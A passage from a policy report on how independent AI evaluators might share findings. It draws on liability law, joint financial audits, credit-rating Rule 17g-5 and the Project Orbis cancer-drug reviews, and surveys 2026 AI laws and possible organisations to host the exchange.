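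The WorldCom court considered the same problem when the company's directors tried to settle. In the court's example, damages were $10 billion and the directors' share was $3 billion, but they could pay only $100 million. The proposed settlement would have left the other defendants responsible for $9.9 billion. The court refused to approve it because the governing statute reduced what the other defendants owed by the directors' full share, to $7 billion. Investors would therefore have borne most of what the directors couldn't pay.

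American securities law also offers a compromise for many defendants who did not knowingly break the law. They pay their own share and, if another defendant can't pay, usually up to half that amount again. Under that formula, each evaluator in the example would pay $15 million and the victims would receive $45 million.

The choice of rule also affects how much testing evaluators do. Suppose an extra week of testing would cost A $1 million. Without it, there is a 5% chance of the $100 million loss, for which A would be partly at fault. With it, the chance falls to 1%, and A will have taken reasonable care and so will owe nothing. The week is worth its cost because it reduces the expected loss by $4 million. But under proportionate liability, it saves A only $500,000 (5% of $10 million). Under joint and several liability, it saves A about $1.7 million (5% of $33.3 million), so A has a financial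 reason to do the extra testing.

Either rule can fail if evaluators expect to use one another's work. Suppose A believes that B will run the extra tests and share the results. The chance of a loss is then 1% whatever A does. If the loss still happens, B will owe nothing, and A and C will each owe $50 million under joint and several liability. A's expected bill is $500,000, less than the cost of the week of extra tests. If B makes the same calculation about A, nobody runs the tests. A record of who tested what before the exchange makes skipped tests harder to hide, and evaluators could agree in advance on who will run which tests.

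The rules also change the value of a warning. Suppose A had warned B about the problem in writing and B had done nothing, so the court put 5% of the fault on A and 15% on B:

| | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | $5 million | $15 million | $10 million |
| Joint and several liability | $16.7 million | $50 million | $33.3 million |

If B ignores A's warning, $5 million of liability shifts from A to B under proportionate liability, and $16.7 million under joint and several liability, compared with equal shares. Joint and several liability therefore gives A a stronger reason to send the warning and B a stronger reason either to act on it or to avoid receiving it. It also discourages a wealthy evaluator, such as Accenture, from working with small non-profits whose shares it might have to pay.

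However, evaluators cannot reliably avoid liability by working separately. Where joint and several liability applies, parties that never cooperated can be jointly liable for a single harm that cannot be divided between them. Two evaluators that separately approved the same dangerous model could therefore owe the same damages as two that had shared their findings, and they would have lost a chance to prevent the harm.

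### When one auditor uses another's work

Financial auditors often need other firms to examine a client's foreign subsidiaries, so auditing standards define who is responsible for the combined result. Under International Standard on Auditing 600, the group auditor is responsible for the whole opinion. It must be satisfied that the other auditors are competent and independent, and it must direct and review their work. Its report normally does not mention the other auditors.

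In the United States, a lead auditor can also divide responsibility with another firm under Auditing Standard 1206 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of listed companies. The lead auditor's report must then make the division clear and disclose how much of the company the other firm audited, for instance as a percentage of assets or revenue.

When several evaluators test an AI system, a lead evaluator could take responsibility for a single overall conclusion, provided its contracts and the others' allowed it to inspect their evidence. Alternatively, the report could divide responsibility, for example by stating that SecureBio tested biological risks and that the lead evaluator did not check its results. Dividing responsibility is more honest when the lead evaluator lacks the expertise or access to review the others' work properly.

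Dividing responsibility works badly, however, when the danger comes from a combination of findings. In the hypothetical cyberattack described earlier, one evaluator showed that the model could break into a weakly defended machine, and the other that it could take over a network from inside. If each were responsible only for its own half, nobody would have to consider whether the model could do both. Even a report that divides responsibility should therefore name someone responsible for the overall conclusion.

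Under either approach, a helper should remain liable for its own carelessness. TÜV's French sister company carried out many of the PIP audits as a subcontractor and argued that only the notified body was responsible. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that the subcontractor was also at fault, because it had taken part in the audits and missed the same discrepancy.

Most evaluators that exchange findings will have no lead auditor. They could still state whether they reproduced each borrowed finding, reviewed its evidence, or are only reporting it. A court or reader could then see how much checking each evaluator claims to have done.

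### Safe harbours, insurance and other protections

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a proposal that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers, or close their accounts, if the researchers follow the law and accepted practices for reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI extended its existing protection to some academic safety research after seeing an early draft. Such a safe harbour prevents retaliation by developers but does not affect victims' claims.

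Brundage and colleagues also discuss protecting auditors from liability, since an auditor might, for example, fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after an honest but unfavourable report. They recommend protecting auditors only if they follow best practice, disclose findings responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. A court could check afterwards whether the evaluator had met these conditions.

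For exchanges between evaluators, a narrower safe harbour might be enough. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from liability for sharing or receiving technical signs of an attack, if they followed its rules. Under the Act, receiving this information also created no duty to act. A safe harbour for AI evaluators would be better if it protected the exchange but still required a reasonable response to a specific, serious warning, because without that duty a warning would lose much of its benefit.

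Evaluators could also protect themselves through contracts. The developer could agree to cover claims against the evaluator (an indemnity), but this offers little protection if the developer is insolvent. A contract could also cap what the developer can recover from the evaluator, but the cap would not normally limit claims by injured people who aren't party to the contract. Only legislation could reliably cap those claims, and a low cap would reduce victims' compensation.

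Insurance protects the evaluator and gives victims a source of money. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from ordinary policies, while others sell special cover for it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments settle requests for exclusions quickly and require explicit AI cover when they buy from frontier developers. They think insurance suits the risks of using AI systems better than the very uncertain risks of frontier development, so it may not cover a catastrophe. Professional policies often exclude problems the insured already knew about, which could make evaluators even more reluctant to receive warnings. Insurers could avoid this by covering warnings that evaluators report promptly.

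Accreditation would give courts a clearer standard for judging whether an evaluator took enough care. Brundage and colleagues propose several levels of qualification and an oversight body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw accreditation. The body could check the quality of an auditor's work by having another auditor repeat it with the same access. But official status should not bring immunity. French courts held TÜV liable even though it was an authorised notified body.

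The protections would have very different effects on the victims of the $100 million loss. These figures assume proportionate liability and evaluators that can pay their shares:

| Arrangement | Victims receive |
|---|---|
| No special protection | $30 million |
| Complete immunity for evaluators | Nothing |
| Conditional safe harbour whose conditions all three evaluators broke | $30 million |
| Legal cap of $5 million per evaluator | $15 million |
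| Developer must carry $50 million of insurance | $80 million |

One objection to complete immunity is that it would leave victims uncompensated when the developer can't pay. Brundage and colleagues accept this danger and say that a safe harbour must avoid a "liability gap" in which neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible. They are also cautious about proposals to protect developers that submit to audits. They think that giving developers broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would make almost everyone worse off.

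Supporters of a safe harbour can reply that liability doesn't help victims if it drives evaluators away. Suppose that, without evaluators, an insolvent developer's system has a 5% chance of causing the $100 million loss, so the expected uncompensated loss is $5 million. If evaluators with complete immunity reduce the chance to 3%, the expected uncompensated loss falls to $3 million. But if they would do the same work while remaining liable for their 30% of the loss, it falls to $2.1 million. Immunity therefore helps victims only if evaluators would otherwise refuse the work or do it much less well.

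A conditional safe harbour could keep most of that benefit, because careful evaluators would have less to fear and victims could still sue careless ones. It would not compensate people harmed by a danger careful evaluators had missed. Those people would need to claim on the developer's insurance or on a compensation fund, which developers could pay into while they were still solvent.

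## What happened in other fields where several assessors examined one firm or product?

Company auditors, credit rating agencies and medicines regulators also examine firms or products that others in their profession are examining. The rules about what they share differ widely:

| Field | What the assessors share | Who reaches the conclusion | Who chooses the assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint financial audits | Plans, evidence and drafts | Both firms, in one signed opinion | The company |
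| US ratings of structured finance | What the issuer supplies | Each agency alone | The issuer, but other agencies may rate uninvited |
| Cancer drugs under Project Orbis | Questions, answers and analyses | Each regulator alone | The company chooses where to apply, and each country has one regulator |

None of these rules began as an experiment comparing sharing with separation, so the evidence about their effects is mostly indirect.

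### Joint audits in France and Denmark

France has required joint audits since 1966, according to Velte (2017). Two firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single opinion. Both are responsible for the whole audit, whereas in the group audits described earlier one lead firm usually is. Supporters hope that a second firm will catch errors the first misses, and that managers will find it harder to pressure two firms than one.

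Denmark dropped a similar requirement. H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, published by the French audit regulator, reports that Danes called second auditors who contributed little "lunch auditors". Such cases were apparently not widespread, but the nickname stuck. After a major scandal at a listed company, the Danish parliament passed a law in 2001 that made the second auditor optional. The share of listed companies choosing a single auditor was 68% in 2005, 82% in 2007 and 98% in 2019.

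Those figures show what companies preferred once they had a choice. The second auditor may still have been useful, because the company pays for the audit while outside investors bear much of the loss if the audit fails.

A second auditor can even make an audit worse. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents a mathematical model in which a big firm and a small firm audit a company together. Each can leave costly work to the other, which economists call free-riding, so the pair may collect less precise evidence than a single firm would.

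As a simplified example, suppose an extra check of a company's warehouses costs $200,000 and reduces the damages that auditors can expect to pay by $300,000. A single auditor would make the check. Two auditors who split the damages 60–40 would save $180,000 and $120,000, so neither would make the check unless they agreed to share the cost.

The European Commission had suggested much the same pairing in 2010, with one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) auditing alongside a smaller firm, partly to open up a market that the four dominated. The European Union's 2014 audit reform left joint audits optional.

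Companies can also shop for a favourable opinion by looking for a new auditor less likely to raise red flags, according to a study of more than 11,000 distressed American companies from 2004 to 2012, reported in Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says*. The American Accounting Association reports that the harm from this shopping was greatest when the company actually switched auditors.

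A joint audit could help here, because a company that replaces one auditor still has to deal with the other, who remembers the dispute. But it could also let managers shop for a favorable opinion without replacing anyone. If one auditor objects to a figure and the other accepts it, managers can side with the second and present the first as unreasonable. The first can still refuse to sign, but refusing is harder when a respected colleague is ready to sign.

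#### Did the second auditor improve the accounts?

A change in Danish law let researchers compare joint and single audits in the same country. They could not observe audit quality directly, so they used "abnormal accruals" as an indirect measure. Accruals are income and costs that a company records at a different time from the cash payment. If accruals are much larger or smaller than the company's business would explain, managers may be manipulating profits and auditors may be letting them.

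Joint audits of listed Danish companies outside the financial sector cost more than single audits between 2002 and 2010, but abnormal accruals did not differ significantly. *From joint to single audits* covers the year Denmark abolished mandatory joint audits and the two years after, and found no difference in quality between audits by a single Big Four firm and joint audits that included one or two Big Four firms. Most of the Danish chief financial officers surveyed for the paper also saw no difference.

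This is fairly good evidence that Denmark lost little when the rule ended, but it has gaps. Abnormal accruals are better at revealing routine manipulation of profits than a rare, enormous fraud, which a second auditor might be most useful for catching. Denmark also has few listed companies, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Finance chiefs may also be biased, because auditors check their work.

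Estimates of the cost vary:

- The consultancy London Economics estimated in 2012 that joint audits raised fees by 25% to 32%, according to Audit Analytics' *Implications of the CMA’s Call for a Joint Audit*.
- IFAC's *Joint Audit*, from the International Federation of Accountants, compares large listed companies in 2017. Audits in France cost 10% to 28% more than in Britain, except at the very largest companies. Other differences between the two countries may explain part of this.
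- Danish companies that moved to a single auditor got discounts, but these don't seem to reflect lasting savings for the audit firms. Some of the apparent cost of a second auditor may therefore have been a temporary price cut by firms competing to be the only one.

The sources also disagree about whether joint audits are worthwhile. IFAC calls the evidence unclear. H2A's study concludes that joint audits cannot by themselves solve market concentration or stop auditors from missing major frauds, but can help if companies actually appoint two good and different firms. This conclusion could fit the Danish results if many second auditors in Denmark did little work, but the same study found that such cases were apparently uncommon.

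The Danish experience suggests that when two AI evaluators sign a report, they may not both have examined the system. A joint team, like METR and Redwood's at OpenAI, could publish a list of who ran each test and who checked it, which would make free-riding easier to spot. The risk is probably greatest when one partner is much larger than the other, as with Accenture and a small non-profit.

Much of the French arrangement would be hard to copy. Accounting standards settle most questions about how to count revenue or debt, so two firms can divide the work without first debating what counts as correct. AI evaluators have no such agreement, for example about how to count a model's cheating. Auditors also have a legal right to see the company's books. The accounts they check cover a year that is already over, whereas a developer can update its model halfway through the tests. The two fields do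 share one weakness, since companies choose and pay their auditors, much as developers usually choose their evaluators.

The studies also compare audits signed jointly by two auditors with audits signed by one. They don't include cases where two auditors report separately, so they cannot show whether separate AI evaluations would be better than a joint one.

### Credit ratings and equal access to the issuer's files

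Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison, because American rules give them access to the same information and leave each to reach its own conclusion. The rules cover structured finance products, such as securities that pay investors from a pool of mortgages. The bank that arranges the sale usually pays an agency to rate the risk of loss and supplies most of the facts about the loans.

An arranger can approach several agencies and hire the one with the most favourable view. This practice, ratings shopping, misleads investors even if every agency is honest and competent. Suppose that a pool of mortgages will lose 5% of its value. Each agency's estimate is right on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the arranger always hires the agency with the lowest estimate, the published estimates will average:

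| Agencies consulted | If their errors are unrelated | If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 4.2% |

If all the agencies published their estimates, the average would return to 5%. The right-hand column shows that shopping is also limited when agencies make similar errors, because the arranger has less choice. But investors then learn less from the agencies' agreement.

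#### How Rule 17g-5 works

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates rating agencies, proposed in June 2008 that an agency should not issue a rating paid for by the issuer unless others could see the information behind it. The SEC wanted other agencies and academics to be able to analyse the same product at the same time, and hoped this would help new agencies compete (Federal Register, 2009).

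The version in force since 2010, an amendment to Rule 17g-5, opens the information only to other registered agencies. The SEC describes the procedure:

1. The hired agency keeps a password-protected website that lists, in chronological order, every structured product for which it is preparing a first rating.
2. Each entry gives the type of product, the issuer, the date the rating process began, and the address of another website where the arranger posts its information.
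3. Other registered agencies can use the list free of charge and as often as they like. The arranger must give them its information at the same time as it gives it to the hired agency.

A registered agency can then publish an unsolicited rating, one the issuer did not order. The SEC later said, in explaining the rule's purpose, that this possibility may make it harder for an issuer to pressure the agency it hired. An inflated rating would be embarrassing if a competing agency with the same files published a much lower one.

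Agencies that use these websites must certify every year that they use the information only for ratings and keep it confidential. DFIN (2023), a company that sells software for the websites, describes a "10 times/10% test" under which a regular user must also rate at least 10% of the securities whose files it opens. An agency that looked at 50 securities would have to rate at least five.

#### Did other agencies use the files?

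It is much less clear how often agencies have used this access, or how many unsolicited ratings have resulted. Agencies have good reasons to hold back, since no issuer pays for an unsolicited rating and a harsh one could offend a future client. The 10% condition stops agencies from collecting competitors' data without producing ratings of their own, but it also discourages an agency that only wants to check whether a competitor's ratings look reasonable.

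In 2013 Kevin Duignan, then head of structured finance at Fitch Ratings, said the rule had eliminated "information arbitrage" because the agencies now all got the same information and knew that they did, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013). Issuers and investors largely praised the requirement too, though they wanted different changes.

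Others were sceptical from the beginning that the rule would put agencies on an equal footing, according to Intralinks' *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?* GlobalCapital's *SEC ratings watchdog floats reassessing rule 17g-5* reports that the SEC's director of credit ratings later hinted that the commission might re-examine whether the rule was effective.

All of these people had a stake in the rule, and their opinions are no substitute for a count of unsolicited ratings or a comparison of ratings with later losses. Duignan's claim is the most believable, because an agency can check whether it receives the same files as its competitors. But equal information was only a means to the rule's larger aims, which were more second opinions and less pressure on the hired agency, and he addressed neither in his remark.

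#### Could AI developers keep a common file?

A developer could make whatever it gives one evaluator available to every other evaluator with a suitable contract. If it described a safeguard test differently to two evaluators, both would see the contradiction without sharing their findings. Evaluators could still design their own tests and reach their own verdicts. Of the rules in these three fields, this one goes furthest in separating sharing developer-supplied information from sharing conclusions.

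It would not reveal what the developer left out of the file. It could even hide a gap like the one in OpenAI's transcripts, which two teams with different selections might notice by comparing them. A developer might also respond by giving everyone less. An evaluator that had negotiated unusually deep access could lose it if the developer had to give the same access to four others.

Conversations are hard to include in a shared file. DFIN notes that rating agencies have different policies on audio communication, such as recorded conference calls. An AI evaluator often learns most from questions and interviews. The developer could send its written answers to every evaluator, but an employee who would speak frankly to one person may not do so in a recording that several organisations will hear.

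Loan pools are also easier to assess than AI models. Loan files contain fairly standard facts, such as loan size and the borrower's payment record, and rating agencies have long-established rating scales. A pool of loans changes less than a model that its developer is still training. The files contain private data about borrowers, but not instructions for bypassing a safeguard. The SEC can also punish a registered agency that breaks the rules, while an AI evaluator's access usually depends on a voluntary contract.

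The rule was legally binding, but foreign regulators and market participants feared that it would disrupt their local markets. In 2010 the SEC temporarily exempted products issued in and linked to markets outside the United States, and in 2019 it made the exemption permanent. A common file for AI evaluators could meet similar resistance, as the American request to withhold models from UK AISI suggests.

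Rule 17g-5 also left the arranger free to choose and pay the hired agency. A common file would not be enough to solve the same problem in AI evaluation. If a developer commissions five evaluations and publishes only the most reassuring one, readers are in the same position as the investors in the table's last row. If the developer also published a list of every evaluation it commissioned, readers would at least know how many results to ask for.

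### Cancer drugs reviewed in parallel

Medicines regulators can share much more than source documents because they have legal powers and confidentiality agreements with one another. In May 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Project Orbis, in which regulators in several countries review the same cancer drug at about the same time. Australia and Canada joined the first review. On 17 September 2019 all three countries approved the combination of lenvatinib and pembrolizumab for advanced cancer of the womb lining, according to *Regulatory Reform Outcomes and Accelerated Regulatory Pathways for New Prescription Medicines*. Canada worded the approved use slightly differently.

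The partners now also include Brazil, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, as FDA's *Project Orbis* lists them. FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions* explains how a review works:

1. FDA or the company proposes a drug, generally one that promises a significant improvement for patients. FDA asks the other regulators whether they want to take part.
2. The company signs a letter that allows FDA to share information with each partner. It needs a new letter for every application.
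3. The regulators hold regular calls, and FDA gives the others its analysis of the data.
4. Before a regulator sends the company a question, it normally shows the question to the others, to avoid duplication. The company sends its answer to every regulator that has received the application.
5. Each regulator completes its own review, negotiates its own label and decides by itself, on its own schedule.

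According to an FDA account of the programme, the agency still does its entire review as usual instead of dividing the work with its partners, and the calls let its staff hear independent views in a process that is normally private.

Not every Orbis review is really simultaneous. Skerritt, Mayer and Francer (2025), in *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*, distinguish three types:

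| Type | When the partner receives the application | Does the partner join the review meetings? |
|---|---|---|
| A | At about the same time as FDA | Yes |
| B | More than 30 days after FDA | Yes |
| C | Usually after FDA has approved the drug | No |

Type C is the most common. A regulator using it already knows FDA's verdict when it begins its review, which is the condition for an information cascade, but it can also see much of the evidence behind that verdict. According to *Project Orbis*, from the British medicines regulator MHRA, type A is the only type under which a partner might decide at nearly the same time as FDA.

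#### Participation and speed

Orbis grew quickly, with regulators receiving 60 applications in its first year. Jenei, Gentilini and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical benefit, reimbursement outcomes, and prices of FDA-approved cancer drugs*, counted 81 approvals through Orbis between May 2019 and November 2023, a third of the FDA's cancer drug approvals in that period. Canada took part in 72% of those reviews, Australia in 67%, the UK in 22% and Israel in 20%. By September 2024, the FDA had approved 101 drugs or new uses through Orbis, 88 of which had also received approval from at least one partner regulator.

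The programme's main purpose was to get drugs to patients sooner, and companies did apply to the partners much sooner than before. The effect on the reviews themselves was mixed. Skerritt and colleagues compare Orbis with the Access Consortium, in which Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK share the work. There, one regulator usually assesses each of the main scientific parts of an application, the others check its assessment, and all of them send the company a single list of questions. Each country still decides alone. The figures show how much longer or shorter the median review was than for comparable drugs outside each programme:

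| Regulator | Access (work divided) | Orbis (reviews in parallel) |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 5 days shorter | 77 days shorter |
| Australia | 27 days shorter | 23 days longer |
| Singapore | 86 days shorter | 94 days shorter |
| Switzerland | 102 days shorter | 120 days shorter |

Dividing the work did not save more time than doing it in parallel. But Orbis handles urgent cancer drugs, while Access covers many kinds of medicine, so the difference may come from the drugs and the priority regulators gave them. Brazil took 50 days longer to review drugs under Orbis than to review other cancer drugs. Sharing findings could also slow down some AI evaluators, which matters when they have only a few days with a model.

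#### When regulators saw the same data and disagreed

Switzerland provides the best evidence about whether regulators still judge for themselves. *Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps* (2024) compares applications to Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, in 2020 and 2021. The last row of the table comes from an earlier summary of the same data:

| | Through Orbis | Outside Orbis |
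|---|---|---|
| Median delay between applying to FDA and to Swissmedic | 33 days | 168 days |
| Median length of the Swiss review | 235.5 days | 314 days |
| Swissmedic reached the same decision as FDA | 21 of 26 (81%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| Swissmedic approved the drug for a narrower use than FDA did | 10 of 20 approvals | 19 of 31 approvals |

In all 15 disagreements, FDA approved the application and Swissmedic did not. Eleven concerned a new use for an existing drug. In the five that went through Orbis, the two regulators had exchanged information but still differed on how much evidence was enough. They disagreed about trials without a control group, groups of patients who did not seem to benefit, and evidence of longer survival that was missing or too early to be convincing.

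The figures hardly support the study's conclusion that Orbis increased agreement between the regulators. At an agreement rate of 76%, about 20 of the 26 decisions would have matched instead of 21, and a difference of one drug could easily be chance. The evidence for reduced delays is much more convincing.

The agreement rate also cannot show whether the exchange improved anyone's judgment. The regulators talked throughout their reviews and published no separate first verdicts, so it is unknown how often a discussion changed a decision, or whether the change was for the better. Swissmedic might have reached the same 21 decisions alone. It regards the results as proof that the collaboration succeeded without compromising patient safety, but neither speed nor agreement measures safety.

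Jenei and colleagues were also sceptical. Drugs that went through Orbis extended patients' lives by a median of 4.1 months, compared with 2.7 months for the FDA's other cancer approvals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Approval also didn't guarantee that patients would get the drug. In Scotland, the body that advises on whether the health service should pay for a medicine recommended all 14 UK-approved Orbis drugs it considered, while its English counterpart recommended six of 15. Uncertain evidence and high prices were common reasons for refusal.

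#### What AI evaluators could borrow from Orbis

The handling of questions would be the easiest part to adopt. Evaluators could show one another their questions before sending them to the developer, and the developer could send its answers to all of them. This would save the developer's time and let a biology evaluator notice a good question from a cybersecurity evaluator. Developers could also adopt the authorisation letter, issuing a short standard one for each new model that names the recipients and gives in advance the consent that contracts like OpenAI's require.

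The Swiss refusals are encouraging because they suggest that evaluators can discuss their findings and still reach different conclusions. Swissmedic disagreed with a much larger regulator that had led the review and shared its analysis. But Swissmedic had little to lose by disagreeing, because it has power and security that few AI evaluators have. It decides which drugs companies may sell in Switzerland, and a company that dislikes its decision cannot take the application to another Swiss regulator.

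*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. Auditors that a company selects have a reason to be lenient so that it will hire them again. Governments tended to be more involved where the risks were serious and uncertain, the checks expensive and the information sensitive. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, and that private auditors, under public oversight, handle work such as governance and security audits. They did not measure which arrangements work best, so their recommendation is more a reasoned proposal than a proven result.

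Medicines regulators also review a more stable product, against firmer standards, than AI evaluators do. Swissmedic and FDA review drugs with the same active ingredient and can examine the same completed trials. Two AI evaluators may receive different versions of a model, with different safeguards, a few days apart. Standards for drug trials have developed over decades, yet regulators with the same results still disagreed about one in five Orbis applications. AI evaluators should therefore expect to disagree at least as often, and a procedure that forced them into a consensus would hide useful information.

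Legal power did not make the exchange secure, because companies can choose which partner countries to apply to. Ringger and Wissinger, in *Project Orbis Participation in the Context of Evolving U.S. Drug Pricing Policies*, reported in November 2026 that participation had fallen noticeably in 2025, though they warn that the recent data are incomplete. They suspect the cause is American policies that tie drug prices to lower prices abroad, since a company that sells a drug early in a cheaper country may have to charge less for it in the United States. If they are right, companies withdrew for commercial reasons unrelated to how well the regulators worked together. AI developers could also withdraw from a voluntary exchange if taking part became expensive.

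## Who should run the exchange, and by what steps?

Unlike the regulators in Project Orbis, AI evaluators mostly have no organiser and no legal powers. To exchange findings, they need someone to keep the records, hold everyone to a timetable and respond when the developer refuses to hand something over. Who could do this depends partly on what the law already allows.

### What do current rules require?

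In early December 2026, none of the rules in this table gave evaluators a procedure for exchanging unpublished findings, and most did not require an outside evaluator at all:

| Rule | Status | Must developers use an outside evaluator? | Who receives the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement against general-purpose models possible since August 2026 | No, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself | The Commission |
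| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | In some situations, if they follow the Code | The EU's AI Office, and the public if the evaluator publishes |
| Commission's rules for its own evaluations | Draft of March 2026 | Does not apply | The Commission, with no duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | The public learns how far outsiders took part |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with effect from January 2027 | No | No rule for evaluators' results |
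| California's SB 813 | Signed in September 2026, with criteria due by May 2027 | No | The state receives yearly reports on evaluators' methods, not on their findings |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Yes, one | A committee of the developer's board |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission's draft rules would let it access a model's weights and give it every level of access the developer's own employees have. It could also order the developer to switch off logging that would track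 the tests, which would help keep evaluators' questions secret.

If the Commission appointed two experts, it could compare their findings without asking the developer's permission. But Article 78 requires it to protect trade secrets, so it could not freely pass what it learned to evaluators with private contracts. Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, asked the Commission to publish summaries of its findings and organise regular meetings where evaluators would exchange methods, but did not ask for evaluators to exchange findings.

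The Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Koivula and Tlaie note that it sets out situations in which developers need independent assessments. After release, developers that follow the Code must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These developers may not retaliate against good-faith testing, and must normally allow publication within 30 business days. A second evaluator might therefore wait six weeks to learn what the first had found.

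California has begun to regulate auditors without requiring audits. SB 813, whose final text appears on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in AI risk. A developer may pay one at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. As far as practicable, the agency must also accept earlier audits that meet its requirements. This avoids duplicated work, but two readers who rely on the same audit share one piece of evidence. An early draft would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but the final law treats an audit only as relevant evidence.

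A companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws to register from 2029. Auditors must describe the limits of each audit and keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Those records would make it easier to compare two audits, but the article mentions no right or duty to show them to another auditor.

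California may go further. In November a panel of experts recommended requiring independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to developers, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. The legislature has yet to act on these recommendations.

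Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. CNBC (2026) reports that independent verification organisations are a key part of the bill, but does not mention any exchange of findings between them. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

Under the White House accord, each company needs only one outside evaluator. Each company also commits to a board committee that hears from its internal and external auditors, according to the text quoted at length in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner,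 Mills and Curi (2026) quote President Trump telling reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", but the quoted text of the accord does not explain how.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Companies about to sign new contracts could add a clause allowing evaluators to exchange findings, which would be much easier than reopening the contracts later.

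### Four possible hosts

| Host | What it can compel | Whom it might favour | What a leak could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own staff, and evaluators through their contracts | Itself | Evaluators' private test questions, and secrets it already holds |
| A consortium of evaluators | Its members, by threatening to expel them | Its founders and their methods | Secrets of every developer its members test |
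| An oversight body for auditors | Accredited evaluators, and developers only if the law requires accredited audits | Large evaluators, and methods it has approved | Little, if it stores no evidence |
| A government agency | Whatever the law allows | National companies, or the government of the day | Findings about many developers, including details useful to criminals or hostile states |

The developer would be the cheapest host because it already has the evidence, the staff and the secure rooms. But one purpose of the exchange is to find contradictions in what the developer told its evaluators, so it would be collecting evidence against itself. It could also pass on reassuring results at once and hold worrying ones until after the release. The board committee in the White House accord would be better placed to receive the findings than the managers responsible for the launch, though its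 directors still answer to shareholders. Someone other than the developer should keep the records, though the developer can reasonably provide the meeting room.

Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia for audits that need more expertise than one organisation has. Such a consortium is closer to a joint audit team than to an exchange between separate evaluators. A standing consortium could also host exchanges, and its members would understand the evidence better than most outsiders. But members compete for contracts and will need one another's cooperation on the next model, so they may be reluctant to record that another member made a serious mistake. A consortium also has no power over a developer that refuses to take part.

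Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit oversight body whose standards would need final approval from the government. The body could accredit only auditors who keep a dated record of their findings. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good audits are. Those assessments would be easier if auditors recorded what they believed before sharing their findings with each other. Brundage and colleagues' summary of who should see full, unredacted reports lists boards, executives and sometimes regulators, but not other evaluators.

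California's Government Operations Agency will have some of these powers. It is due to write procedures for suspending a verification organisation over conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity. However, designation is voluntary, and the agency must consult working groups that include engineers from AI companies. These engineers will give useful technical advice, but they will also help write the rules for the people who check their employers.

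A government agency can be the strongest host or a weak one, depending on its legal powers. The European Commission can demand access. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that the US government's pre-release reviews are voluntary. UK AISI's temporary exclusion in September showed that access can also depend on foreign policy.

Governments may not be open about what they do with findings either. The White House finished its framework for voluntary reviews by 1 August but would not say whether it planned to release it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the White House then declined to publish the framework. If a government this closed ran the exchange, evaluators would have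 little way of knowing who else would see their findings.

An oversight body seems the best choice for ordinary exchanges, provided it holds as little confidential material as possible. It can record the dates and check that both evaluators followed the procedure, while the evaluators share evidence directly or leave it on the developer's premises. A government agency would be better placed to receive urgent warnings and act on them.

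No such oversight body exists yet for frontier AI. Until one does, two evaluators could agree on a third organisation that has no contract with the developer. That organisation would depend entirely on their cooperation, but it would need no legal power to keep dates and lists.

### Could developers pay through a common fund?

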